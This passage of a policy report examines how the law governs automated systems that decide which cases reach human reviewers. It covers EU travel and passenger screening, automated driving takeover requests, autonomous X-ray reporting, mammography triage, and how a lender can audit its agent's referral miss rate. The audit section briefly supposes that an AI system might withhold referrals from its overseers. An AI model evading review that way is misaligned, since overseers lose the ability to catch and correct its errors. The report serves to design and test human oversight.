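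The official's freedom to decide depends on the type of hit. The unit must refuse if an EU database lists the passport as stolen or contains an alert refusing the traveller entry. For most other hits, it must assess the risk before deciding. The wording is strictest for the risk indicators, which compare the applicant with groups that the authorities consider risky. The unit may never decide automatically on the basis of such a hit and must assess the individual in every case.

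The system can therefore approve an application on its own but cannot refuse one. A traveller who gets a refusal can appeal.

### Who sets the ETIAS risk indicators

People set the risk indicators in stages. Under Article 33 of Regulation 2018/1240, the European Commission defines the risks and must review them at least every six months. The Central Unit turns these risks into indicators that combine details such as age range, sex, nationality, place of residence, education and occupation. An indicator may not rely solely on age or sex, and may not use information that reveals characteristics such as race, religion or political opinion.

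The Commission's sources include statistics on overstaying and on refused authorisations. The refusal statistics could mislead the Commission because the system approves every application without a hit. Suppose two groups of 1,000 applicants each contain 20 people whom an official would refuse. An indicator flags everyone in the first group, and officials find all 20. It flags nobody in the second, so the system approves all 1,000. The recorded refusal rates are 2% and 0%, and this difference could appear to justify the indicator, even though officials would have refused the same number in each group. Overstaying figures are less prone to this error because they also cover travellers the indicator did not flag.

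The same problem could affect a lender that used its officers' refusals to decide which applications to refer to them. Officers can refuse applications only in the groups they see. A random audit would give the lender refusal figures for the other groups.

Regulation 2018/1240 does not expressly require officials to examine a random selection of applications without hits. It does require the Central Unit to carry out regular audits, including of the effect on fundamental rights, and an independent fundamental rights board has access to these audits. The Central Unit must also publish how many authorisations the system issues automatically and how many applications people process. These figures would measure how much people review, but not whether the system sends them the right applications.

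If an application produces no hit, officials have no general power to take it over before the system approves it. A national unit must annul an authorisation if evidence shows that the applicant did not meet the conditions when it was issued, and must revoke it if the applicant no longer meets them. The system also compares valid authorisations with new watchlist entries. The unit can therefore correct an approval later, but only if new information reaches it.

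The regulation also requires Europol or the member state to assess, before adding someone to the watchlist, how the entry could affect the share of applications that people process manually. An entry with a common surname and no date of birth, for example, might send thousands of harmless travellers' applications to officials. The lender's referral threshold also affects how many cases people review, but the AI Act does not specifically require the lender to estimate the number of extra reviews when it adjusts the threshold.

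### Every match in air passenger data

EU law on air passenger data has similar stages, but the consequences can be more serious. Directive 2016/681 requires airlines to send booking data to a passenger information unit in each country, which screens the data for links to terrorism and serious crime. The CJEU considered the directive after a human rights organisation challenged the Belgian law that implements it. *CJEU Case C-817/19*, a summary by the EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA), reports that the court found no ground to invalidate the directive, provided that member states interpret it in line with fundamental rights.

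In the screening process described in the CJEU's *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), software compares each passenger's data with databases and with criteria that people have set in advance, such as a travel pattern typical of drug couriers. If the software finds a match, a member of the screening unit must review it individually by non-automated means before passing it to the police or another competent authority. That authority may not base a decision with serious consequences for the passenger on the automated result alone.

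The court insisted on individual review partly because the software made errors. It noted that in 2018 and 2019, reviews found that at least five of every six people the software identified were false positives. Without review, those passengers could have been referred to the police.

These figures also suggest that reviewers did not simply accept the software's matches, since they often rejected them. In the SCHUFA case, by contrast, a low credit score almost always led to a refusal.

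The court also required member states to give staff clear, objective criteria for deciding whether a match really points to a possible offender and whether the screening discriminates. Staff must document their work. They may not pass on a match if they find no reasonable suspicion or have reason to believe that the result is discriminatory. If the software's result differs from the reviewer's, the authority that receives the case must, where applicable, prefer the reviewer's.

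The criteria must take account of circumstances that count in a passenger's favour as well as against them. The passenger information units must review the criteria regularly, partly to reduce false positives. They have no corresponding duty to have people examine passengers who produced no match. This is understandable in a judgment about passengers' rights, because the software does not harm passengers it does not flag. But the judgment offers little help in finding dangerous passengers whom the software missed.

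### Why the court excluded self-learning systems

The directive requires "pre-determined" criteria. According to the court, this rules out machine learning systems "capable of modifying without human intervention or review the assessment process", including the criteria and their weights. Suppose the software starts with a rule about passengers who pay in cash and change flights at the last minute. If it later gives more weight to cash payments because recent matches involved cash, nobody set the new rule in advance.

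The court also objected that people might be unable to find out why an opaque system had produced a match. A reviewer who does not know why the system flagged a passenger cannot properly check whether the suspicion is justified. The court thought such technology could make both the individual review and the monitoring of whether the screening is lawful redundant. It could also deprive passengers of an effective legal remedy, since they would struggle to show that a result was discriminatory.

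The court did not give passengers a right to see the criteria during the administrative procedure. But passengers must be able to understand how the criteria and the software work, so that they can decide whether to go to court. A Verfassungsblog post on automated border decisions (2023) emphasises that transparency matters for the choice to appeal as well as for the appeal itself. The court that hears the case must be able to examine the criteria. The passenger must also be able to examine them, unless state security is at stake.

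### How far the ruling reaches beyond passenger data

The argument from the word "pre-determined" applies less readily outside the passenger data directive, where the word comes from, because neither Article 14 of the AI Act nor Article 22 of the GDPR contains it. The AI Act also has rules for high-risk systems that continue to learn, so a lender could not breach the Act merely because its agent learns.

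The ETIAS regulation describes the screening rules as an algorithm that compares applicants with specific indicators, and makes the Central Unit responsible for defining, assessing and revising those indicators. An algorithm that revised the indicators on its own would be doing a task that the regulation gives to people.

The argument about opacity could apply more widely because it depends on the right to an effective remedy in Article 47 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. It should matter whenever a public authority applies EU law and an automated flag can lead to serious consequences. The court had already required individual review of positive results in its 2017 opinion on passenger data sent to Canada and in *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), which concerned automated analysis of phone and internet data. Biltgen (2024), a judge who sat in the passenger data case, discussed *La Quadrature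 du Net* in a speech on automated decision-making.

All three cases involved large-scale surveillance of people who were mostly not under suspicion. A court might accept less demanding safeguards for a tax return or a loan. The Charter is addressed to EU institutions, and to member states when they implement EU law, so a private lender's customers would have to rely mainly on the GDPR and other legislation.

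Commentators may also disagree about which learning systems the ruling excludes. *A Directive altered beyond recognition* reads the passage as an attempt to limit the use of self-learning algorithms in developing the criteria. The court's wording is narrower in one respect, since it describes systems that change their assessment "without human intervention or review". If software proposed a new travel pattern, and staff examined it, adopted it and kept it fixed until the next review, the criteria would still seem pre-determined.

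It is less clear whether the ruling allows a trained model that no longer changes. Such a model avoids the objection about self-modification, but the objection about opacity remains if its criteria consist of millions of numerical weights. Staff may be unable to state those criteria, let alone show that they are specific and take account of circumstances in the passenger's favour.

The court's concern about opacity would apply differently to the lender. An officer who receives a referred application can read the payslip and bank statements and decide without fully understanding why the agent referred it. A passenger data reviewer often has less to go on, because the match may be the only reason anyone is interested in the passenger. In the lender's case, opacity is more damaging when the agent refuses an application without referring it, because the agent's reasons may be all that the applicant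 can challenge.

### When a denial triggers the review

Under California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, software used by health insurers may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues must decide whether the care is medically necessary, taking into account the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

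Suppose a doctor asks an insurer to pay for a knee operation. If the software classifies the operation as unnecessary, a professional has to decide, even if the software is 99% confident. The lender's agent, by contrast, refers doubtful applications but refuses on its own when it is confident.

A regulator can easily check an outcome rule by taking a list of denials and looking for the professional who made each one, without working out which cases the software should have flagged as difficult. The rule also protects patients from the errors a model is least likely to flag, such as a high-confidence denial based on a misread scan report.

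SB 1120 does less to prevent mistaken approvals, which can harm patients by leading to unnecessary operations. Its ban covers only denials, delays and modifications, which appears to leave insurers free to approve care automatically, although the statement that only a professional may determine medical necessity could support a stricter reading. The law requires insurers to review the software's performance and outcomes periodically and to keep it open to inspection by regulators, but it does not require random checks of approvals.

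An outcome rule also does not guarantee a careful review. If a professional confirmed 300 proposed denials in an eight-hour day, each would get less than two minutes on average, and the duty to consider the patient's history and circumstances would be hard to fulfil.

### The four regimes compared

| Regime | Who sets the criteria | Outcomes that may be automatic | Random checks | Whether officials can take any case |
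|---|---|---|---|---|
| German tax assessments | State tax authorities, in agreement with the federal finance ministry | Any assessment, including one that demands payment | Required | Yes |
| EU travel authorisation | The Commission defines the risks and the Central Unit sets the indicators | Approval | Not expressly required, but the Central Unit must carry out regular audits | No general power before approval; later annulment or revocation on specified grounds |
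| Air passenger data | Passenger information units, with the competent authorities | No further examination | Not expressly required | Only specific cases, after a reasoned request |
| California health insurance | The insurer, within statutory limits | Approval, on the usual reading | Not expressly required | A licensed professional takes every denial, delay or modification; no express rule on approvals |

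In three of the four regimes, software can complete a case alone only if the result favours the person or leaves them alone. German tax law is the exception, since an automated assessment can require someone to pay thousands of euros. It is also the only one of the four that expressly requires random checks and lets officials select any case. Legislators may not have planned this pattern, but it makes sense because reviewing only the flagged cases is not enough protection when a case can end badly for someone without a human looking at it.

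A lender could send all 2,000 refusals to staff, as under ETIAS and SB 1120. Or it could let the agent refuse applications on its own but add the German safeguards, including a field where applicants can explain why they want an officer to review their application. If 3% of the 10,000 applicants used the field, officers would receive up to 300 more files a month. Adding these safeguards would not give the lender a legal basis for the automated refusals, because the Fiscal Code authorises tax offices, not banks.

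Approvals also need more care in lending than in travel. A tourist who is authorised by mistake usually suffers no harm, but a borrower may spend years repaying a loan the agent should have refused. Random checks of approvals would therefore be useful even if staff decided every refusal.

### Whether rule-based filters are a precedent for a model's judgement

One could object that these laws are poor precedents because the software they authorise mostly applies rules. People decide which lists and indicators to use, and the software finds the matches, such as a passport on the list of stolen documents. An agent that decides for itself whether a payslip looks suspicious makes a choice that people make in advance under ETIAS.

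*Evolving AI based automation* (Galetta and Hofmann 2023) also supports this objection. It argues that the law authorising an automated decision system in public administration should specify the system's capabilities in advance and in relatively detailed terms. It also calls for detailed reasons for each decision, especially about the information used, because human review depends on them. By these standards, a general instruction to refer difficult cases would not be detailed enough, and each referral would need an explanation.

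Under Section 35a of Germany's general Administrative Procedure Act, federal authorities may issue a fully automated decision only if a legal provision allows it and the decision involves no discretion or margin of assessment. Tax law has its own rules, but most tax assessments also leave little discretion, because the same facts should produce the same tax. Lenders have more discretion, since two banks can reasonably reach different decisions about the same applicant.

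The objection is weaker for the German tax system, because the Fiscal Code does not limit the risk management system to fixed conditions. A tax office may already use a trained model to choose cases, and taxpayers would have no way of knowing. Even the ETIAS indicators do more than look up names. The regulation classifies the screening rules as profiling because they use characteristics such as nationality and occupation to predict whether someone poses a risk.

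So the statutes support some use of statistical selection, particularly where people choose and review the criteria and can add other cases. A score threshold that the lender has tested and keeps fixed is fairly close to this. An agent that may stop at any step for reasons nobody listed is less comparable. None of the four regimes expressly authorises software to use open-ended judgement to decide when an official should see a case.

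The safeguards in these statutes, however, apply to AI models more readily than the permission does. German tax offices must check random cases even if their software only applies a list of conditions. Such a list can miss cases that its authors did not foresee. A model can too, and it would be strange to require less checking of it because its selection rule is harder to inspect.

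## Vehicles and medical devices that call for a human

A car travelling at 130 km/h leaves far less time for human review than a tax return or loan application, which can usually wait a day. The rules on automated driving therefore specify when the system must call for a person, how long that person has to respond, and what happens if nobody does. Medical imaging allows more time, but the software may decide whether a radiologist looks at a scan at all.

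### A takeover request, step by step

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer, brake and accelerate without driver input. They may operate only on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists, where the two directions of traffic are physically separated. The original version allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h, and the version in force since January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h. The details may have changed again, because the Council of the EU lists amendments to the regulation on the agenda of a UN meeting in June 2026.

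Suppose a driver switches the system on and starts watching a film on the car's display. The system must issue a takeover request, which the regulation calls a "transition demand", in situations that include these:

- A planned event is approaching, such as the driver's exit. The request must come early enough for the car to stop before the exit if the driver does nothing.
- The system detects an unplanned event, such as roadworks, bad weather or missing lane markings.
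- A fault prevents the system from meeting the regulation's requirements.
- The driver leaves the seat for more than a second, unbuckles the seat belt or appears to be unavailable.

The system may judge the driver available only if it has detected at least two separate signs of availability in the last 30 seconds, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement. If it detects fewer, it warns the driver at once and must issue a takeover request within 15 seconds. A driver who falls asleep should therefore trigger a request within about 45 seconds.

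Once the system issues the request, the film stops and the driver gets a visual warning and a sound or vibration. The car keeps driving itself, and the warning must intensify within four seconds. If the driver still hasn't responded, the system starts a fallback called a minimum risk manoeuvre, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the request began. It switches on the hazard lights, brakes fairly gently and stops in the safest place it can reach. Cars approved for more than 60 km/h must be able to change lanes to get there. The system then turns itself off, and the car stays where it is until someone drives it.

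At 130 km/h, a car covers about 361 metres in ten seconds. Braking at the regulation's usual limit of 4 m/s² takes another 163 metres. If the car did not slow down during the request, it would travel more than half a kilometre between the first warning and stopping, and it may only detect an obstacle when it is much closer than that. The regulation therefore requires the system, while active, to avoid every reasonably foreseeable and preventable collision, whether or not it has issued a request, rather than relying on the driver to prevent a crash.

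This also gives some protection when the system fails to detect that it needs a person. The manufacturer must declare the types of situation that trigger a request to the driver, and an independent technical service assesses the system. The conditions for a request are mostly fixed, but software still has to recognise them. If it misclassifies roadworks as an open lane, the driver may get no request.

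According to the regulation's introduction, the driver can override the system at any time, but the detailed rules contain exceptions. The system may weaken or suppress a driver's input if it detects that the input is about to cause a collision, and it may delay switching off until an emergency manoeuvre is over. Article 14(4)(e) of the AI Act leaves room for similar exceptions because it requires that a system can stop "in a safe state".

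### Who is liable before and after the request

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* ties criminal liability to the takeover request. While an authorised self-driving feature is on, the person in the driving seat is the "user-in-charge" and commits no offence, such as speeding, through the way the car drives. The user remains responsible for other duties, such as being fit to drive and paying tolls. According to Shakespeare Martineau's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on*, each authorised vehicle must have a registered entity that is responsible for how it drives.

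After a takeover request, the user keeps the immunity until the end of the transition period, which is the time allowed for taking control. They then lose it even if they have not touched the wheel, unless the offence results from the car failing to cope safely with a user who does not respond, which its authorisation requires it to do. For example, a user who slept through a request might have a defence if the car then swerved into another lane.

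The rules on proof make the car's records important. A user who claims immunity must prove that they were the user-in-charge and that the transition period had not ended. To rely on the exception, the user only needs to present enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then prove beyond reasonable doubt that the exception does not apply.

If the car should have issued a request but didn't, the user keeps the immunity, so the Act avoids making the human a "liability sponge" for situations that the machine failed to refer. A user who takes over in a dangerous situation that the car created also has some protection if they then drive as a careful and competent driver would. These sections did not take effect when Parliament passed the Act, and the government has said it aims to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027.

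German law requires more of the driver. Under section 1b of the Road Traffic Act (*Straßenverkehrsgesetz*), drivers may turn their attention away from the road while an approved system is driving, but must stay alert enough to take over. They must do so without delay when the system issues a request, or when they realise, or should realise from obvious circumstances, that the conditions for using it no longer hold. If heavy snow has covered the lane markings and the car has issued no request, a German driver who keeps watching a film could be at fault, whereas a British user-in-charge would still be immune from prosecution for the way the car drives.

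Under German law, a vehicle's keeper is liable for compensation regardless of fault, while the driver can avoid liability by showing that they were not at fault. The lack of a takeover request would help the driver show this, but it would not be enough on its own if the danger was obvious. The German rule allows for the possibility that a person may notice something the system has missed. Its weakness is that drivers who are permitted to look away must still notice when the road needs their attention again.

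### Vehicles with nobody at the wheel

Since 2021 the German Act has also covered driverless vehicles, and its rules for them come close to authorising self-triggered review. A natural person called the technical supervisor must be able to switch off the driving function and approve manoeuvres remotely. If the vehicle can continue only by breaking a traffic rule, such as crossing a solid line to pass a parked lorry, it must put itself in a minimal-risk state. It then proposes a manoeuvre and sends the supervisor the information needed to assess the proposal.

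The supervisor's main duties begin when the vehicle sends a signal. They do not have to watch every journey, but the vehicle may drive only in an operating area that the authorities have approved. The vehicle must also refuse a manoeuvre from the supervisor if it would endanger people. German law therefore allows a machine to decide when to call a human, but it also specifies what the machine must do while it waits.

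On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs (2026), which tracks vehicle rules, lists it as Regulation 185, covering cars, buses, goods vehicles and some light vehicles. Manufacturers must present a safety case, an evidence-backed argument that the system poses no unreasonable risk, and must run a safety management system. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes a parallel global regulation that requires virtual, track and real-road testing, as well as monitoring and reporting after deployment.

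The new regulation will probably not take effect before 2027. Regulation 157 entered into force in January 2021, seven months after its adoption (United Nations, 2020).

Article 14 of the AI Act does not apply directly to any of these driving systems. Article 2(2) exempts AI in products covered by certain older laws, including those on motor vehicle approval, from most of the Act's requirements. When the European Commission adopts new rules under those laws for AI that serves as a safety component, it must take the requirements for high-risk systems into account, including Article 14. The vehicle rules therefore cannot prove that self-triggered review satisfies Article 14, but they show what regulators required when they allowed it where a system's failure to call for a human can kill someone.

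### Chest X-rays that no radiologist reads

ChestLink is software that identifies "high-confidence normal" chest X-rays and writes the final reports for them without a radiologist. It leaves all other X-rays for people to read. Oxipit, its original developer, had it certified in Europe in 2022 as a Class IIb medical device, the second-highest risk class. The imaging company Sectra has since bought Oxipit, according to AuntMinnie's *Sectra completes acquisition of AI firm Oxipit*.

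*AI Enters the Radiology Department* reports that before the software works alone at a clinic, Oxipit tests it on the clinic's own X-rays to see how many it can confidently classify as normal, then evaluates it again after installation. The company says the software processed more than 500,000 X-rays in pilots with 99% sensitivity and no clinically relevant errors, according to AuntMinnie's *Oxipit secures CE Mark for autonomous imaging AI*. Sensitivity here is the share of abnormal X-rays that the software does not classify as normal, so it would miss 1% of them.

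To keep the miss rate this low, the software has to refer many normal X-rays too. In a Danish study described in AuntMinnie's *AI autonomous reporting could improve workflows*, ChestLink recognised 120 (28%) of the 429 X-rays that radiologists classified as normal. Those 120 were 7.8% of all the examinations, so radiologists would still have had to read more than nine in ten.

The same threshold can produce a different share of wrong reports in different places. Suppose that the software misses 1% of abnormal X-rays and recognises 28% of normal ones. In a hospital where 720 of every 1,000 X-rays are abnormal, it would automatically report about 85 as normal, and seven of those reports, or about 8%, would be wrong. In a clinic where only 200 of every 1,000 are abnormal, it would report 226 as normal, and two of those reports, or less than 1%, would be wrong. The error rate depends on the local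 patients, so a general certificate for the software cannot replace a test on them.

A sick patient can also have a normal X-ray. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan even if the X-ray shows nothing. Software that analyses only the image would have no basis for referring this patient. Nash and colleagues propose letting clinicians request a radiologist's review, which would help if the clinician realised that the software had not taken the symptoms into account.

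European certification lets a company sell the software for this purpose, but a hospital may still be unable to use it that way. UK radiation law requires someone to evaluate and record the result of almost every medical exposure. The NHS AI and Digital Regulations Service's *Complying with Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations (IR(ME)R)* states that only qualified human operators can be responsible for this evaluation and that AI may only support their decisions. Nash and colleagues conclude that the law currently prohibits autonomous reporting.

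Oxipit's *UKIO 2025 reflections* (2025) suggests getting around this by having a radiologist sign off the automatic reports, backed by thorough quality assurance. But the Royal College of Radiologists' *IR(ME)R* (2026) advises that someone who delegates a task must still oversee, review or check the work before signing for it. Opening each image would remove most of the time saving, while a radiologist who signs a list of 80 reports without opening any resembles the hiring manager who rejects candidates after glancing at a red score.

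The EU's AI Act places medical devices on a different list from vehicles, so Article 14 is due to apply directly to certified software like ChestLink from August 2028. The Act's grace period may cover versions already on the market. In December 2025, the Commission proposed moving medical devices to the same list as vehicles, which would end Article 14's direct application to them.

### One radiologist or two

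The evidence from breast cancer screening is better, but it concerns a less drastic use of software. European programmes normally have two radiologists read each mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether software could decide which mammograms need a second reader.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or screening with AI between April 2021 and December 2022. In the AI group, the software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas in those that scored 8 or more. One radiologist read mammograms with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. Radiologists made every decision about whether to recall a woman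 for further tests.

| Result | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found between screening rounds | 82 | 93 |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. The last row, from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, covers interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a normal screening result and the next round. Interval cancers matter most for judging the software's selection, because they include cancers in women whose low-scoring mammograms had only one reader.

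The final analysis by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, so the result met their standard. It does not establish that the software reduced interval cancers, because the confidence interval extends to an increase of 18%. Sensitivity improved from 73.8% to 80.5%.

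The trial cannot show how much of the improvement came from choosing the right mammograms for a second reader. Radiologists also saw the risk scores and the marks on suspicious areas, and either could have helped them find more cancers. Hernström and colleagues wanted the scores to make radiologists less likely to recall women at low risk and more careful with women at high risk. This influence is milder than the over-reliance on a system's output that Article 14 treats as a danger. The radiologists did not simply follow the software, since they recalled only 38.9% of the women in its highest risk group, although they were told to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

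Good overall results can also hide a weakness for one type of case. Radiologists in the AI group found 31 invasive lobular cancers, which can be hard to see on a mammogram, while those in the other group found 40. The difference could easily be due to chance, and a separate study did not find that such cancers tend to get low scores. But a provider should look for patterns like this.

MASAI supports using software to decide which cases get extra human attention. At least one radiologist looked at every mammogram in the trial. The equivalent for the lender would be one officer who decides all 10,000 applications and a second who checks the 500 that the agent selects. MASAI didn't test automatic decisions like the lender's other 9,500, or even automatic reports on normal chest X-rays, so it isn't evidence for either.

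### What a general-purpose agent lacks

Regulators and researchers accepted these arrangements under conditions that do not automatically apply to an AI agent built on a general-purpose model. The car's system can start only on a certain type of road. *The UK’s Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, by 39 Essex Chambers, explains that a UK authorisation must specify the locations and circumstances in which the vehicle can drive itself. ChestLink reads only chest X-rays. A general-purpose agent may be able to attempt almost any task its tools permit, but the lender can give its agent an operating domain by having separate software block everything except, say, loans under €25,000 to salaried applicants.

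A limited domain also makes the trigger easier to test. Engineers can place an obstacle on a track, and researchers can compare a risk score with a biopsy. The lender's provider can test for known faults such as forged payslips, but nobody can list every situation in which an agent that escalates on its own judgement should stop.

Tests also go out of date when the software changes. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of a mammography model on past cases. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. It did no better on interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, giving 44.5% of them the top score against 45.0% for the older version. A clinic that sent women with the top score to a second reader would have sent different women after the update.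 The improvement on screen-detected cancers, taken alone, would have made the new version look better at catching what radiologists miss.

Systems in both fields also have a safe default. If the driver does not respond, the car stops. If ChestLink is not confident, the X-ray stays on the radiologist's list. When MASAI's software failed to analyse 342 mammograms, they went to standard double reading. By contrast, an agent that proceeds unless someone objects within an hour treats the overseer's absence as consent. An agent can easily stop before a loan is paid out, but stopping is harder halfway through refinancing, when it may have closed the customer's old credit line without opening the new one. The provider would have to arrange the steps so that the agent can pause between them without leaving the customer worse off.

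Regulation 157 also requires the car to check that a driver is available before it needs one. Few offices do anything similar. The lender could have its agent stop accepting applications when the referral queue is longer than the officers can clear in two days, so that a staff shortage does not pressure them to approve referrals quickly.

Monitoring after approval may be the hardest part to copy. Doctors find interval cancers when women develop symptoms, whatever score the software gave. Automatic chest X-ray reports have no equally reliable check. Nash and colleagues warn that hospitals usually find reporting errors by comparing radiologists' work, which is impossible if no radiologist read the image. They suggest having radiologists read a random sample of the "normal" X-rays, because people report too few faults in medical devices for a hospital to rely on complaints.

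The lender will learn about bad approvals when borrowers stop paying, but it will learn much less about wrongful refusals, because people who were refused a loan cannot show that they would have repaid it. For many of an agent's other tasks, such as answering correspondence or editing records, there may be no later event that reveals a mistake.

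## How to tell whether a system refers the cases it should

When no later event reveals an agent's mistakes, someone has to look for them. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively. If the system chooses which cases they see, how effective their oversight is depends partly on how many of the agent's errors reach them, which the lender can measure.

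The files an agent refers show how often it was right to ask for help, but not whether it referred every case it should have, because they leave out the cases it decided confidently but wrongly.

The European Data Protection Supervisor monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), which does not offer legal interpretation, lists several flawed assumptions about human oversight, including that automated systems will hand unusual cases over to a human. Systems often cannot reliably assess the limits of their own competence, and even a system that detects high uncertainty may carry on if nobody has built a way for it to hand over the case. One of the paper's examples is Babylon Health's symptom checker, which failed to detect serious conditions such as heart attacks.

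### Miss rate and precision

Suppose the lender's agent, deciding alone, would get 200 of the month's 10,000 applications wrong, meaning that a careful officer with the full file would have decided them differently.

| | Agent would be wrong | Agent would be right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referred | 120 | 380 | 500 |
| Unreferred | 80 | 9,420 | 9,500 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The miss rate is the share of cases needing review that the system does not refer, which is 80 out of 200, or 40%. The precision of referrals is the share of referred cases that needed review, which is 120 out of 500, or 24%. The error rate among unreferred cases is 80 out of 9,500, or 0.84%.

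The provider could truthfully advertise that more than 99% of unreferred applications have the right outcome, even though two in every five errors never reach an officer. The agent still selects far better than chance. A random selection of 500 applications would contain about 10 of the 200 errors, for a miss rate of 95% and a precision of 2%.

Judging an agent's referrals requires both its miss rate and its precision. An agent that referred every application would have a miss rate of zero but a precision of only 2%. If it referred only one obviously forged application, it would have perfect precision but miss the other 199 errors.

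The number of missed errors matters as well as the rate, because a regulator who looked only at the miss rate could prefer the worse agent. Suppose an agent makes 200 errors and refers 120 of them. An update reduces its errors to 50, and the new version refers 10. The miss rate doubles from 40% to 80%, but the number of applicants who get a wrong outcome without review falls from 80 to 40.

The lender can measure precision with little extra work, since officers decide every referred application and can record when they disagree with the agent. To estimate the miss rate, it also needs people to examine unreferred cases that the agent did not help choose, as German tax offices must do with randomly selected returns.

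### What an audit of 300 cases can show

Suppose officers audit a random 300 of the 9,500 unreferred applications each month, which takes 100 hours at 20 minutes a file. They should find two or three errors on average. But each file has a 99.16% chance of being free of error, so the chance of finding no errors in 300 files is 0.9916^300, or about 8%. The lender would therefore get a clean audit about one month in thirteen, even though the agent misses 40% of its errors.

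An audit that finds no errors may also fail to rule out a high miss rate. If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding no error in n files is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A clean audit of 300 files therefore rules out only error rates above about 1%, with 95% confidence. An error rate of 1% would mean 95 wrong outcomes a month among the 9,500 applications. Officers found another 120 errors among the referrals, so the agent would have missed 95 of 215 errors, or 44%. This is above the agent's true miss rate of 40%, so the audit could not rule out the true rate.

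Larger samples exclude more, but they take more of the officers' time:

| Unreferred cases audited | Officer time | Chance of a clean audit if 80 errors exist | Error rates a clean audit excludes | Miss rates a clean audit excludes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 100 hours | 8% | Above 1% | Above 44% |
| 600 | 200 hours | Under 1% | Above 0.5% | Above 28% |
| 1,000 | 333 hours | Under 0.1% | Above 0.3% | Above 19% |
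| 3,000 | 1,000 hours | Practically zero | Above 0.1% | Above 7% |

A larger sample also gives a more precise estimate when officers do find errors. Three errors in 300 files are compatible with about 20 to 275 wrong outcomes a month among the unreferred applications. Eight errors in 1,000 files narrow the range to about 33 to 150.

The lender can collect the sample over several months. Auditing 300 files a month produces 3,000 in ten months, and the lender can combine the results if the agent, the escalation rule and the mix of applicants stay much the same. If the provider replaces the underlying model in the sixth month, the results from the first five months are weak evidence about the new version.

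These calculations assume that officers notice every error in the files they audit. If they notice only 80%, the chance of a clean audit rises from 8% to 13%, and the lender will underestimate the error rate in the other months too. Officers should therefore decide each audited application before they see the agent's decision. The EDPS suggests a similar order for tasks that are not urgent, because it makes automation bias easier to detect.

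### Errors concentrated in one group

The agent can also treat one group badly without this showing in the average. Suppose that self-employed people submitted 950 of the 9,500 unreferred applications, and that 40 of the 80 errors are among them. Their error rate is 4.2%, about nine times the rate for everyone else. A random sample of 300 would include only about 30 of their files, with a 28% chance that none contained an error. If officers instead audited 150 files from self-employed people, the chance of finding no errors would be well under 1%. The lender would then have to give these files less weight when estimating the overall error rate, since it had sampled them more heavily.

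The EDPS recommends representative samples that can reveal different effects on different groups. It also suggests auditing more of the cases where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. Sampling by low confidence needs care when the agent itself decides which cases to refer, because those are the cases it came closest to referring. The lender should therefore choose at least part of the sample at random.

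The EDPS has two further reservations about sampling. First, officers review a decision only after it has taken effect, when harm may already have occurred. The lender could avoid this by selecting about 14 applications each working day and holding their letters and payments until an officer had checked them. Second, errors outside the sample may go unnoticed, so the lender has to follow up what the audit finds. For example, if officers discover that the agent misreads one employer's payslips, staff should search the other unreferred cases for payslips from that employer.

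Planted cases measure the miss rate more directly. The provider could create 50 applications with known faults, such as forged payslips and false addresses, and see how many the agent refers. If it refers 30, the estimated miss rate is 40%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 26% to 55%. This test takes little of the officers' time, but it covers only faults that somebody thought of, and a random audit may turn up others. A system might also withhold referrals, which is another reason to choose the audit sample at random.

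### Whether language models can tell when they are likely to be wrong

How much auditing an agent needs depends partly on how reliably the underlying model declines questions it can't answer correctly. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures this with a benchmark of 3,000 factual questions in areas such as business, law and health. The model may answer or decline each question.

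Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. If a model fails to answer 100 questions correctly, giving wrong answers to 60 and declining 40, its rate is 60%. This resembles a miss rate, because it measures how often a model goes ahead when it should have stopped.

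The best models differ widely on this measure. GPT-6.2 Astra, released by OpenAI in November 2026, had a rate of 59% at its maximum effort setting, and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol had 55%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Huxiu's *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026) reports 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, up from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, released shortly before. The benchmark lists Carbon at 4% on medium effort, so a provider could change how often its agent guesses just by adjusting a setting.

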